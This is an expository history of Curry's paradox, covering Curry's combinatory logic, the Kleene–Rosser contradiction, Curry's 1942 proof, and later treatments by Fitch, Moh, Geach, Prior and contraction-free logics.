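# Haskell Curry's 1942 paradox: its original statement, history and names

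## Curry's combinatory logic and the Kleene–Rosser contradiction, 1930 to 1941

Curry's paradox is an argument that seems to prove any claim, true or false. Let P be the claim, and take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then P." A few ordinary steps of reasoning about the word "if" seem to prove the sentence, and P along with it. The American logician Haskell Curry (1900–1982) published the argument in 1942 as a proof about formal systems rather than a puzzle about an English sentence. Formal systems are artificial languages with exact rules for deriving one formula from others. Curry's proof grew out of the failure of two such systems, one by Curry himself and one by Alonzo Church.

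### A logic of functions, without types

Around 1930, logicians had two standard ways of avoiding paradoxes. Bertrand Russell's theory of types sorts predicates into levels and lets a predicate apply only to things on a lower level, so no predicate can apply to itself. Ernst Zermelo's set theory restricts which conditions define a set. Church, a young mathematician at Princeton, called both "somewhat artificial" in *A Set of Postulates for the Foundation of Logic* (1932) and proposed a logic without levels. He meant to avoid paradox by allowing a predicate to have no truth value for some arguments.

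In May 1922 Curry began reading Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* and found two rules of inference in its first chapter. One was modus ponens: from A and "if A then B", infer B. (From "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the road is wet", infer "the road is wet".) The other allowed any formula to be substituted for a variable, and Curry noticed that this rule was much more complicated. Seldin, a former doctoral student of Curry's, traces combinatory logic to this observation in *The Logic of Curry and Church* (2008). Curry tried to break substitution into elementary steps, and by 1927 he had a handful of operators, which he called combinators. He learned from a library search at Princeton that Moses Schönfinkel had already presented the idea in a 1920 talk at Göttingen. But Schönfinkel had given no axioms or rules for equality, which left room for a dissertation. Curry wrote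 it at Göttingen and published it in 1930.

Curry and Church both took the function as their basic notion, while most of their contemporaries took the set. A function here is a rule that turns an argument into a value. The one basic operation is application, and fx stands for the value of f for the argument x. Church's lambda notation names functions. For example, λx.x² is the function that squares its argument, so (λx.x²)3 = 3² = 9. Functions of two arguments need no separate treatment. Addition applied to 3 yields the function "add to 3", which yields 7 when applied to 4, and fxy is short for (fx)y. Predicates are also functions, and their values are propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry on Curry's Paradox* gives the example of evenness, which yields a true proposition when applied to the number two.

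Without types, one can write xx, the application of x to itself. This is pointless for the squaring function but makes sense for the identity function, which returns its argument unchanged and so gives itself when applied to itself. If x is a predicate, xx is the proposition that x is true of itself. For example, "is a predicate" is true of itself.

A combinator is an operator defined entirely by how it rearranges, repeats or drops the things it is applied to. Combinators can express what lambda notation expresses, but without variables. Curry's thesis took four as basic. They appear in bold to distinguish them from the letters A and B, which stand for statements.

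| Combinator | Rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | **B**xyz = x(yz) | applies y first, then x to the result |
| **C** | **C**xyz = xzy | swaps two arguments |
| **W** | **W**xy = xyy | repeats an argument |
| **K** | **K**xy = x | drops an argument |

One calculates by replacing the left side of a rule with its right side. For example, the rule for **W** turns **WK**x into **K**xx, and the rule for **K** turns **K**xx into x. So **WK** is the identity function, which Curry also wrote as **I**. In the same way, **WI**x becomes **I**xx and then xx, so **WI** expresses self-application, λx.xx, without a variable.

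For any expression X built from combinators and a variable x, there is a term F that does not contain x and for which Fx = X. Curry proved this by showing how to construct F, using **K** to remove variables that X does not need, **W** to repeat those that occur more than once, **C** to put them in order and **B** to insert the parentheses. He called this property combinatory completeness. Every function that can be defined with a variable therefore has a name in the system, even a strange or circular one, and the paradoxes depend on this.

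So far the thesis system has only equations between terms, and Curry could prove it consistent. He planned to add logical notions such as implication (X ⊃ Y, "if X then Y"), the quantifier "for every", and equality. He called the enlarged subject illative combinatory logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Haskell Brooks Curry (1900-1982)*, he coined "illative" from *illatum*, a form of the Latin verb for "conclude". The thesis had symbols for the logical notions but hardly developed them. A 1934 paper gave axioms for implication and equality.

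### The rules for "if"

In that paper Curry proved that his axioms justify conditional proof, the rule that if B follows from the supposition A, one may assert "if A then B". For example, one can suppose that a number is divisible by four, deduce that it is even, and then assert "if a number is divisible by four, it is even". Mathematicians reason this way all the time, so a logic that did not allow it would be an awkward foundation for mathematics.

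A less familiar rule, contraction, leads from "if A, then if A then B" to "if A then B". For example, "if it rains, then if it rains the match is off" implies "if it rains, the match is off". The rule looks obvious, and anyone who accepts modus ponens and conditional proof must accept it too. Given "if A, then if A then B" and the supposition A, modus ponens yields "if A then B". A second modus ponens, again from A, yields B. Since B follows from the supposition A, conditional proof yields "if A then B". The derivation uses the supposition A twice, much as **W** uses its second argument twice.

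A foundation for logic must above all avoid triviality. A system is trivial if it proves every statement expressible in it. For example, a trivial arithmetic proves 0 = 1 as well as 0 = 0. Curry called this "inconsistency", and *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (Curry 1942) opens by defining the word in that sense. Many logicians call a system inconsistent when it proves some statement and its negation, but Curry's definition also applies to systems that have no negation.

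### Russell's paradox as a function

Russell's paradox usually concerns the class of all classes that are not members of themselves. It is very short when stated with predicates instead of classes. Let R be λx.¬(xx), where ¬ means "not". Then R is true of a predicate exactly when that predicate is not true of itself. Applying R to itself gives RR = ¬(RR), so the proposition RR equals its own negation.

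Combinatory completeness guarantees that R exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradoxes and Contemporary Logic* constructs it as **W**(**BN**), where **N** is negation, since **W**(**BN**)x = **BN**xx = **N**(xx). The logician Frederic Fitch pointed out in 1936 that this construction depends heavily on **W**. One starts with a function of two arguments, "x is not true of y", puts the same thing in both places, and treats the result as a new function of one argument, a step that is unavailable to someone who rejects **W**.

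Church and Curry both knew about R and kept it. The equation RR = ¬(RR) lets one infer RR and ¬(RR) from each other, but this gives a contradiction only if one of them can be proved. The law of excluded middle, on which every proposition is either true or false, would be enough to derive the contradiction. Church therefore restricted that law so that RR need be neither. He also had to give up, in certain cases, the principle that a statement is false if a contradiction follows from it. Otherwise ¬(RR) would be provable without excluded middle, and RR would follow from it.

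Curry's idea was that RR is a meaningful term that does not denote a proposition, so the laws of logic do not apply to it, because they are about propositions. In *The combinatory foundations of mathematical logic*, an address on his programme, Curry (1942) even counted the presence of such terms "an advantage", because one could then analyze the paradoxes inside the system. But he had left restricting the logical axioms to propositions for a later stage, and Kleene and Rosser found the contradiction before he had done so.

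### The contradiction of 1935

In his 1932 paper, Church left open whether his system was consistent and proposed to test it by deriving consequences from it. The first list of axioms soon turned out to be contradictory, and he published a revised list in 1933. Meanwhile, he had set a graduate student, Stephen Kleene, to work on the theory of numbers within the system. Kleene showed that the system was adequate for elementary arithmetic. This result supported its use as a foundation for mathematics, but Kleene's work also provided most of the material later used to prove the system inconsistent.

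Another of Church's students, J. Barkley Rosser, told Curry in December 1933 that he thought he could prove Church's system inconsistent. On November 15, 1934, Kleene and Rosser wrote to Curry to apologize and tell him that his system was inconsistent too. They published their proof in *The inconsistency of certain formal logics* (1935). It adapts a paradox that the French mathematician Jules Richard published in 1905.

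Richard's paradox concerns the decimals between 0 and 1 that can be defined in finitely many words of French. These decimals can be listed by ordering their definitions by length and then alphabetically. We can then define a new decimal whose nth digit differs from the nth digit of the nth decimal on the list. The new decimal differs from every decimal on the list. Yet this definition uses finitely many words, so the new decimal should be on the list.

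One may well reply that "definition in French" is too vague a notion to put in a list, and the Italian logician Giuseppe Peano replied more or less that, holding that the example belonged to linguistics and not to mathematics. In the systems of Church and Curry the reply is not available, because there everything is exact. Kleene and Rosser used functions on the natural numbers instead of decimals, and provability instead of definability. In outline:

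1. The system has terms for the numbers and for functions on them. Call a function provably total if the system proves that it yields a number for every number.
2. Give each term and each proof a code number, as Kurt Gödel had done in 1931. The system can then run through its own proofs and list the provably total functions: f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on.
3. The system also proves that the list is as it should be: for all numbers n and m, fₙ(m) is a number.
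4. Define g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1. By combinatory completeness there is a term for g, and by step 3 the system proves that g is total.
5. So g is itself on the list, say as fₖ. But then g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, and a number equals its own successor.

The contradiction depends on step 3. Ordinary arithmetic can list its own provably total functions without contradiction. But if it is consistent, it cannot prove that every function on the list is total, so it cannot prove that g is total, and g is not on the list. Earlier in 1934, Church had used Richard's paradox in this way to obtain a kind of incompleteness theorem about statements of totality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits that theorem with prompting Kleene and Rosser's work. They discovered that the two new logics can prove the corresponding statement about their own functions, which makes both logics inconsistent.

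If some number equals its successor, every formula is provable. This is easiest to check in a system with **K**. Subtracting the same number from both sides gives 0 = 1. Church represented the number n as an instruction to apply a function n times. If 0 and 1 are equal, applying f no times gives the same result as applying it once, so x = fx for every f and every x. For any formula P, let f be **K**P, the function whose value is always P. Then x = P for every x, so all terms are equal, and since some formula is provable, P is provable as well. Gödel had shown that a consistent system of the usual kind cannot prove its own consistency, and Church had hoped that his system might be different enough to escape the theorem. Kleene (1981) later noted that the system does prove its own consistency, because it proves every formula.

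Rosser (1984) recounts this episode in *Highlights of the History of the Lambda-Calculus* under the heading "A Debacle". Church, Kleene and Rosser gave up the search for a logic without types and kept the part of Church's system that deals only with functions, the lambda calculus, which Church proved consistent in 1935. Curry, by contrast, congratulated Kleene and Rosser. In a reply that Seldin prints, he told them he did not believe they were sorry, since they must be full of the "profound satisfaction which comes from doing something worth while". His 1934 paper had shown that every system of a certain kind has a strong form of conditional proof, one that covers "for every" as well as "if". He took the new proof to show that any system with that property is inconsistent, so a consistent logic must be weaker, and he thought this a positive result of some value.

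### Curry's analysis of 1941

Curry now wanted to find out exactly what had gone wrong or, in a phrase that Seldin quotes, to study the contradiction "so as to lay bare its central nerve". He published the results in *The paradox of Kleene and Rosser* (Curry 1941), on pages 454 to 516 of the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*.

Its main result is that two attractive properties exclude each other. One is combinatory completeness. The other, which Curry called deductive completeness, is the property that conditional proof holds without restriction. Church and Curry had each wanted a system with both, and Curry concluded that any such system is trivial. This is a real advance on 1935, since it concerns a whole class of systems instead of two particular lists of axioms. For systems that have **K**, the derivation was also simpler than the one Kleene and Rosser had given. (The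 lambda calculus of Church's group had no counterpart to **K**, because it admitted λx.M only where x actually occurs in M.)

Still, the argument remained a refinement of Richard's paradox, so Curry had to develop a portion of arithmetic inside the system, assign code numbers to terms, and construct an operator that recovers a term from the numeral for its code. The derivation relied on equality, arithmetic, the coding, implication and "for every", which made it hard to tell which of them was responsible for the contradiction. Curry suspected his axioms for "for every", which was reasonable because the totality of a function is a claim about every number. His much shorter proof of 1942 showed that he was wrong.

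## Curry's 1942 proof: any claim from implication alone

Curry's proof appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in September 1942, on pages 115 to 117. He reused the title of Kleene and Rosser's paper, *The inconsistency of certain formal logics*, "in deference to the work of the original discoverers". But he no longer considered the contradiction theirs, because it now rested on "an entirely different principle". Curry wrote that he could reach the result through a "very much simpler argument" and from weaker assumptions by starting from paradoxes other than Richard's. His main construction relies only on the opening definitions of his 1941 paper, not on its arithmetic.

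### The assumptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Curry's theorem for combinatorially complete systems in which one may always replace a term by an equal one. Such a system is trivial if its conditional obeys modus ponens, contraction (from A ⊃ (A ⊃ B), infer A ⊃ B) and identity (the system proves A ⊃ A for every term A).

In 1941 Curry had made a stronger assumption, unrestricted conditional proof. Besides contraction, it yields identity, since A follows from the supposition A. It also yields "if A, then if B then A", because one can suppose A, then B, and never use B. The 1942 theorem does not need that formula. This matters for relevance logics, a later family of systems that reject the formula because B may have nothing to do with A. Some of them keep identity, contraction and modus ponens, and Bimbó (2006), in *Curry-type paradoxes*, notes that switching to relevant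 implication does not avoid the paradox.

The new theorem also does without the combinator **K**, so it applies directly to Church's kind of system.

### The lemma

The core of the proof is the lemma that if some term A equals A ⊃ P, the system proves P. Here is a modern reconstruction from the three rules above.

1. A ⊃ A, by identity.
2. A ⊃ (A ⊃ P), replacing the second A in line 1 by its equal, A ⊃ P.
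3. A ⊃ P, by contraction.
4. A, because A equals the formula in line 3.
5. P, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.

The derivation does not depend on what P is, so the system can prove 0 = 1. It can also prove a true theorem that took someone years to prove, in just five lines. This is just as bad, because the same five lines would prove the theorem even if it were false.

No line of the proof contains "not" or "for every", so Church's restriction on the law of excluded middle does not block it. The proof also does not use the principle that everything follows from a contradiction. Seldin writes that it showed Curry that the axioms for implication were enough to cause the paradox.

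Curry later found a variant that does not need the identity rule. It uses a term A that equals A ⊃ (A ⊃ P) and takes contraction, (A ⊃ (A ⊃ P)) ⊃ (A ⊃ P), as an axiom. The part before the main ⊃ equals A, so the axiom becomes A ⊃ (A ⊃ P). That formula also equals A, so A is a theorem. Two uses of modus ponens then give P.

### A predicate modelled on Russell's

The remaining step is to find a term that equals "if this term, then P". Curry sketched two ways to construct one and described the first as "based on the Russell paradox". In the definition of Russell's predicate R, he replaced "x is not true of itself" with "if x is true of itself, then P". In lambda notation, the new predicate is H = λx.(xx ⊃ P).

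The same predicate can be built from combinators. Let **If** be implication written as an operator, so that **If**xy is x ⊃ y. We first need a function G that turns any x into x ⊃ P. The combinator **C** swaps two arguments, so G can be **C** **If** P:

Gx = **C** **If** P x = **If** x P = x ⊃ P.

Now let H be **W**(**B**G), which is the earlier construction of R with G in place of negation. The rules for **W** and **B** give

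Hx = **W**(**B**G)x = **B**Gxx = G(xx) = xx ⊃ P.

This holds for every x, including H itself, so HH = (HH ⊃ P). The lemma, with HH as A, then yields P. Such an H exists for every formula P, so the system proves every formula.

In words, H is the property that a thing has if its being true of itself implies P. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017) uses "time is infinite" for P. The statement that H is true of itself is then equivalent to "if H is true of itself, time is infinite", and five lines of logic seem to prove that time is infinite.

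Curry's paradox is closely related to Russell's. Many logics define "not A" as "if A, then absurdity". In those logics, R is H with an absurdity for P, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Curry's Paradox* points out.

### Two kinds of repetition

Two steps in the proof have the same form, since each uses one thing twice. The combinator **W** puts x in two places to form xx, and contraction merges two occurrences of the condition A into one. If we read A ⊃ B as the type of functions from A to B, **W** has type (A ⊃ (A ⊃ B)) ⊃ (A ⊃ B), which is the contraction axiom.

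A logician can therefore try to block the proof at either place. One cannot build H without **W** or some other means of repeating an argument. If the logic lacks only contraction, HH still exists, but the derivation stops at HH ⊃ (HH ⊃ P).

Fitch had already tried to do without **W** six years before Curry's proof, with the paradoxes of set theory in mind. His *A system of formal logic without an analogue to the Curry W operator* (1936) has no theory of types and keeps negation, ordinary implication and excluded middle. It restricts which predicates can be formed. If the system has the relation "x admires y", for example, it does not always have a predicate that is true of exactly those who admire themselves. Fitch wrote that the set-theoretic paradoxes do not arise in his system and that it seemed free from other contradictions. But the loss is considerable, since ordinary mathematics often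 turns a relation into a predicate in this way. Squaring a number, for instance, is multiplication with the same number in both places. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the paper as a brief sketch covering only a fragment of classical logic.

### The construction with numerals

Curry described his other construction as "based on the Epimenides paradox". Epimenides was the Cretan who supposedly said that Cretans always lie, and logicians often use his name for the Liar paradox, which arises from the sentence "This sentence is false". Church pointed out in a 1942 review that Curry's construction is a variant of a different paradox, which Kurt Grelling and Leonard Nelson published in 1908.

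Grelling's paradox concerns words that do not describe themselves, which are called heterological. "Long" is heterological because it is not a long word, whereas "short" is a short word and so describes itself. If "heterological" is heterological, then it describes itself, so it is not heterological. If it is not heterological, then it does not describe itself, so it is heterological.

Curry's version replaces "does not describe itself" with "describes itself only if P". Suppose some word u describes exactly the words that describe themselves only if P. Then "u describes itself" is equivalent to "if u describes itself, then P", which is what the lemma requires.

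The formal system has no words in this sense, so Curry used numerals as names. Each term X has a code number, and ⌜X⌝ is the numeral for that number. The operator T that Curry had constructed in 1941 recovers a term from its numeral, so T⌜X⌝ = X. Let U be λx.(Txx ⊃ P). Applied to a numeral, U takes the term that the numeral names, applies that term to the numeral, and forms the implication from the result to P. For the numeral of U itself, this gives

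U⌜U⌝ = T⌜U⌝⌜U⌝ ⊃ P = U⌜U⌝ ⊃ P.

So U⌜U⌝ can serve as A in the lemma. This construction takes far more work than the one with H, because T depends on the arithmetic and coding of the 1941 paper. It has some independent interest because U is applied to a name of itself, whereas H is applied to H. The circularity therefore involves the relation between an expression and what it stands for, as in paradoxes about language. The construction still depends on combinatory completeness, which guarantees that there is a term for U.

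### What Curry owed to Carnap

Curry wrote that work by Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, had suggested "the central idea of the new derivation". He cited Carnap's 1934 article on the antinomies and the incompleteness of mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is puzzling because Carnap discusses the paradoxes of Russell and Grelling, the models for Curry's two constructions, but nothing in his discussion resembles the proof of the lemma.

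In a footnote, Curry also refers to a summary of Carnap's work in the second volume of Hilbert and Bernays's *Grundlagen der Mathematik* (1939), which suggests that he had in mind a general result about self-reference. In 1931 Gödel had constructed a sentence that in effect ascribes unprovability to itself. Carnap observed that the same method yields, for any property the system can express, a sentence that ascribes that property to itself. According to the encyclopedia, this generality may have led Curry to try a property involving implication.

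The proposal is a conjecture, but it fits what Curry already knew. He had analyzed Russell's paradox with combinators in 1934, and his 1942 paper cites that analysis, so he could build a term like RR without Carnap's help. The construction works for any function G, since the term **W**(**B**G) applied to itself is a term A with A = GA. (Curry later called an operator that produces such a term for every G the "paradoxical combinator".) Carnap may have contributed only the idea that G could be something other than negation.

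### Curry's remedy

Curry treated HH as he treated RR, as a meaningful term that does not denote a proposition, rather than banning H or HH. The rules for "if" therefore do not apply to HH, and even line 1 of the derivation, HH ⊃ HH, is illegitimate. Curry published this remedy before the paradox, in an address on the foundations of combinatory logic. According to the bibliography dblp, the address appeared in the June 1942 issue of the journal. In a footnote, Curry cites his proof as "not yet published".

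Every function G has a term A with A = GA. For the function that adds one, this gives a term t with t = t + 1, even in the pure theory of combinators, which is consistent. No contradiction follows, because t is not a numeral and the laws of arithmetic hold only for numbers. Curry treats HH similarly. The encyclopedia article *Combinatory Logic* says more generally that a combinatorially complete system cannot exclude the paradoxes, and that one must explain them in the part of the theory that deals with logical notions.

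Curry needed rules for deciding which terms are propositions, since otherwise he might seem to exclude HH only because it causes trouble. He wanted the system itself to contain these rules. According to Seldin, Curry's 1942 programme was to define a class of "canonical" terms, prove that conditional proof holds for them, and then prove the resulting system consistent. He planned to do this for three kinds of system, which took different logical notions as basic. He postponed the programme in May 1942, when he left for war work in applied mathematics.

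Another option is to keep all the terms as propositions and weaken the logic of "if". Curry considered and rejected this in *Combinatory Logic* (1958), written with the Belgian logician Robert Feys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his objection that the available logics were either ad hoc or not "adequate for mathematics". The objection was strong in 1958, because logicians had little experience of working without contraction, which anyone relies on who supposes that a number is even and uses the supposition twice in a proof. It is weaker now, because logicians have used contraction-free logics systematically since the mid-1980s.

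Removing contraction from the rules for "if" is not enough to block the paradox. Robert Meyer, Richard Routley and Michael Dunn showed in 1979 that the repetition can also come from "and". They assumed modus ponens as a law, ((A ⊃ P) and A) ⊃ P. If A equals A ⊃ P, this becomes (A and A) ⊃ P. Since "A and A" is equivalent to A, this gives A ⊃ P, and A and P follow as before. Someone who gives up contraction must also give up either this law or the equivalence of A with "A and A".

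### The later consistent systems

Curry's own remedy took a long time to carry out. In the second volume of *Combinatory Logic* (1972), he and his coauthors proved the consistency of some systems that restrict the logical rules to a class of canonical terms defined outside the system. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of the volume's systems that express the restriction in their own axioms later turned out to be inconsistent.

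Barendregt, Bunder and Dekkers made the breakthrough in *Systems of illative combinatory logic complete for first order propositional and predicate calculus* (1993). They wrote that earlier systems had been either too weak to interpret ordinary logic or too strong, and sometimes inconsistent. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Illative combinatory logic* explains one of their systems, which can express that a term is a proposition. Its rule of conditional proof lets one infer A ⊃ B from a derivation of B from A only after proving that A is a proposition.

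In Curry's paradox, we suppose HH. Since HH equals HH ⊃ P, modus ponens gives P. An unrestricted rule would then let us assert HH ⊃ P without the supposition, and P would follow. The new rule requires a proof that HH is a proposition. To show that an implication is a proposition, one must first show that its antecedent is one. But HH is the implication HH ⊃ P, whose antecedent is HH, so one would already need to have shown that HH is a proposition. The consistency proof shows that if P is unprovable, the system cannot prove in any other way that HH is a proposition.

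The three authors also proved that their translations of ordinary logic into such systems are complete. An ordinary formula is provable exactly when its translation is, so the extra terms do not let the system prove any formula it should not. They said that this fulfilled the programme of Church and Curry. That claim is fair if the programme was to base logic on a consistent system of combinators, but both men also wanted a foundation for mathematics, and first-order logic is only a first step towards one. Czajka (2013), in *Higher-order illative combinatory logic*, proved the consistency of a system that goes beyond first-order logic. The strongest system in Czajka's thesis incorporates classical higher-order logic and can interpret a great deal of mathematics.

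### Terms and sentences

Curry's remedy depends on a feature of his systems that ordinary language lacks. HH is a name, formed by applying one term to another, and a name can denote something other than a proposition. "Paris" is a name, for example, but nobody would infer anything from "if Paris, then P". Curry could therefore say that HH is meaningful and still exclude it from the rules of logic.

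This reply is not available for "If this sentence is true, then P", because that is already a sentence, and the usual rules of logic apply to sentences by virtue of their form. Later writers call a sentence a Curry sentence if a theory makes it equivalent to "if this sentence holds, then P". The closest counterpart to Curry's view is that a Curry sentence is meaningful but does not express a proposition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, remarks by Saul Kripke (1975) may contain a version of this view, and Laurence Goldstein (2000) later defended it. Such a view needs its own account of when a grammatical, meaningful sentence expresses a proposition, and Curry's rules for combining terms do not supply one.

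## From formal systems to sentences: Fitch, Moh, Geach and Prior, 1952 to 1955

Curry had found his paradox in specialised systems of combinators. Between 1952 and 1955, Frederic Fitch, Moh Shaw-Kwei, Peter Geach and Arthur Prior extended it to sets and then to ordinary sentences. They also began the still unsettled argument about which rule to give up.

### Fitch's set

Fitch, who had tried to do without **W** in 1936, moved the paradox into set theory in his textbook *Symbolic Logic* (1952). In naive set theory, every condition one can state determines a set of exactly the things that meet it. Let C be the set of all x such that, if x is a member of itself, then P. In symbols, C = {x : x ∈ x ⊃ P}, where ∈ means "is a member of".

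If P is true, everything meets this condition and C contains everything. If P is false, only things that are not members of themselves meet it, and C is Russell's set. (This takes "if A then B" to be false only when A is true and B is false.) So we should need to know whether P is true before we can tell what C contains. But the following argument seems to settle the matter without any information about P:

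1. Suppose C ∈ C.
2. Then C meets the condition for membership in C, so C ∈ C ⊃ P.
3. P, by modus ponens from lines 1 and 2.
4. C ∈ C ⊃ P, by conditional proof, now without the supposition.
5. C ∈ C, because line 4 states that C meets the condition.
6. P, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 5.

Fitch avoided the paradox by restricting what counts as a proof. In his systems one can derive line 4 but not line 5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the restrictions apply to global features of a derivation, so whether one may take a step depends on how one reached the line before it. As a result, "C ∈ C ⊃ P" is provable and "C ∈ C" is not, although they are equivalent on the naive view.

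With this repair, modus ponens no longer holds in general, which is a serious loss. If one mathematician proves A and another proves "if A then B", anyone may normally conclude B, but in Fitch's system one would first have to inspect both proofs. Akama and Miyamoto (2008), in *Curry and Fitch on Paradox*, call the restrictions "rather ad hoc" and point out that two proofs can each obey them while the proof that joins the two does not. The restrictions did allow Fitch to prove that his system is consistent.

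### Moh's repeated "if"

Moh's *Logical paradoxes for many-valued systems* (1954) starts from the three-valued logic of the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, in which Russell's paradox does not lead to a contradiction. A statement in this logic has the value 1 (true), 0 (false) or ½. "Not A" has the value 1 − A, and "if A then B" has the value min(1, 1 − A + B). A conditional is therefore fully true unless B has a lower value than A, in which case its value is 1 minus the difference.

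Russell's proposition equals its own negation, so its value v must satisfy v = 1 − v, which gives v = ½. Curry's original version is harmless too. If P is false, "if this is true, then P" has the value 1 − v, so it can also be ½. Curry's proof fails in this logic because contraction is invalid. When A is ½ and B is 0, "if A then B" has the value ½, but "if A, then if A then B" has the value min(1, 1 − ½ + ½) = 1, so contraction would lead from a fully true premise to a half-true conclusion.

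Moh's idea was to repeat the condition. He worked with classes, but the arithmetic is the same for sentences. With P false, the values are:

| If the sentence has the value | "if this is true, then P" has the value | "if this is true, then if this is true, then P" has the value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ½ | ½ | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

A sentence must have the same value as itself, so we need a row in which the first number matches the number for that sentence. The single conditional has such a row, at ½, but the double conditional does not.

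The reason is that Łukasiewicz's logic has a weaker form of contraction, which reduces three repetitions of a condition to two. If we treat "if A, then if A then B" as a new kind of conditional, it obeys identity, modus ponens and ordinary contraction, so Curry's lemma applies to it. Moh called the general rule "absorption of order n".

With four values, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the double conditional can take the value ⅔, since 2 − 2 × ⅔ = ⅔. But a triple conditional needs ¾, which is not one of the four. In general, n repetitions need the value n/(n + 1). Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, notes that Moh's argument rules out every version of the logic with finitely many values.

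If every number between 0 and 1 is a value, all of these sentences have a value, and one can consistently add a truth predicate that obeys the naive rules. But the sentence "For some number n, n repetitions of 'if this is true' lead to an absurdity" still causes trouble. If its value is below 1, enough repetitions bring the conditional up to 1, so the value should have been 1. If its value is 1, every such conditional has the value 0, so the value should have been 0. Bacon uses this to prove that the theory is ω-inconsistent, which Greg Restall had first proved by other means. The theory proves that some number has a certain property, but also proves that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number. Such a theory is not trivial, but it cannot be a correct account of the ordinary numbers.

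### Geach's six steps

The British philosopher Peter Geach published the two-page article "On Insolubilia" in *Analysis* in January 1955. Its title is the medieval name for paradoxes like the Liar. He needed neither combinators nor sets, only the naive view of truth, on which one may always infer a statement from the statement that it is true, and the other way round. (Martin Löb published a similar argument the same year.)

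One might complain that "this sentence" is a suspicious phrase. Geach avoided it by describing a sentence through quotation and replacement. Here is a simplified device of that kind. Define the *self-quotation* of an expression as what we get by replacing the letter "x" in it with the whole expression in quotation marks. Now take the expression "If the self-quotation of x is true, then P". Its self-quotation is the following sentence, S:

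> If the self-quotation of "If the self-quotation of x is true, then P" is true, then P.

S is about the self-quotation of a certain expression, and that self-quotation is S. No word like "this" occurs in it, and anyone can check the replacement letter by letter. Geach added that Gödel's method of coding expressions as numbers would serve as well. The argument then runs:

1. S is the sentence "if S is true, then P", by the construction.
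2. If S is true, then if S is true, then P. (The naive view lets us go from the truth of S to S itself.)
3. If it is the case that if S is true, then P, then S is true. (The naive view also lets us go back.)
4. If S is true, then P, by absorption from line 2. Absorption is Geach's word for contraction.
5. S is true, by modus ponens from lines 3 and 4.
6. P, by modus ponens from lines 4 and 5.

This is close to the proof of Curry's lemma, but Curry could calculate that HH equals HH ⊃ P, while Geach gets the two directions (lines 2 and 3) from a view about truth that most people hold without having studied logic.

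Geach argued that changing the rules for "not" is not enough to save naive truth or naive sets. Such a change can deal with the Liar sentence, which is true if and only if it is not true. In classical logic any statement follows from this, but that can be prevented by allowing that a sentence is neither true nor false, or that a contradiction does not imply everything. Russell's paradox can be handled in the same way. But Geach pointed out that "a queer sort of negation" is no help with S, because "not" does not occur in the argument. Removing negation from the language would not help either. Anyone who wants to keep naive truth or naive sets must change the rules for "if".

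The reply is correct, though it does not show that every logic with a weak negation fails. S produces no paradox in Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, because that logic lacks contraction; a paradox arises there only with Moh's double conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that Geach had this logic in mind, although he cited Moh.

Geach also objected to Fitch's restriction on proofs. Following Moh, he tentatively suggested that absorption is at fault. Dropping a rule has one clear advantage over Fitch's method, since two correct proofs can still be joined into a third. But absorption follows from modus ponens and conditional proof, so a logician who drops it must also explain what is wrong with that derivation, a question Geach left open.

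### Prior's proof that God exists

Later in 1955, the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior discussed the paradox in "Curry's Paradox and 3-valued Logic". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with perhaps the most intuitive version. Let C be the sentence "If C is true, then God exists." The usual steps prove that God exists. But if C is instead the sentence "If C is true, then God does not exist", the same steps prove that God does not exist, so the argument supports neither believers nor atheists.

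As with Curry's own proof, the argument would be bad even if its conclusion were true. Scha (2025) notes in *The paradoxicality of Curry* that several standard definitions of paradoxicality don't capture this. Under them, a Curry sentence is paradoxical only if P is a contradiction, because only then does it behave like the Liar.

Prior also compared Curry's paradox with Russell's, and observed that even Russell's uses "only those properties of negation which it shares with implication". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells this out. Write #A for either "not A" or "if A, then P". Two properties are enough for a paradox:

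| Property | With "not A" for #A | With "if A, then P" for #A |
|---|---|---|
| If A and #A are both provable, so is P | a contradiction implies everything | modus ponens |
| If #A follows from A, then #A is provable | what implies its own negation is false | contraction |

Suppose some sentence M is equivalent to #M. Then #M follows from M, so by the second property #M is provable. Since M is equivalent to #M, M is provable too, and P follows by the first property. This argument covers the Liar, Russell's paradox and Curry's paradox. Rejecting excluded middle is not enough by itself to block them, because negation has both properties in intuitionistic logic, the best-known logic without that law.

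Graham Priest has argued for a version of the principle that paradoxes with the same structure should have the same solution, yet his own theory treats the Liar and Curry's paradox differently. He accepts the Liar sentence as both true and false, so he gives up the first property for "not". For "if", he gives up contraction and does not count Curry sentences as true. According to the encyclopedia, this is acceptable because a theorist has to show that each operator lacks one of the two properties, which need not be the same one each time.

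### What logicians have given up since

In 1979 Meyer, Routley and Dunn repeated Geach's point for the relevance logics E and R. In these logics a contradiction does not imply everything, so they looked like a good basis for a set theory that tolerates Russell's contradiction. But both logics have contraction, and naive set theory based on either is trivial. Akama and Miyamoto credit this 1979 paper with the first explicit statement that a logic without contraction blocks Curry's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Moh, which seems right, since his paper had already singled out the rule.

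Most mathematicians keep classical logic and avoid the paradox by restricting sets. In Zermelo's set theory, one can only collect members of an existing set a. The closest equivalent of Fitch's set is then c, the set of all x in a such that x ∈ x ⊃ P. The argument above still works if c is a member of a, so it proves "if c ∈ a, then P". If P is false, this means only that c is not a member of a, which is harmless.

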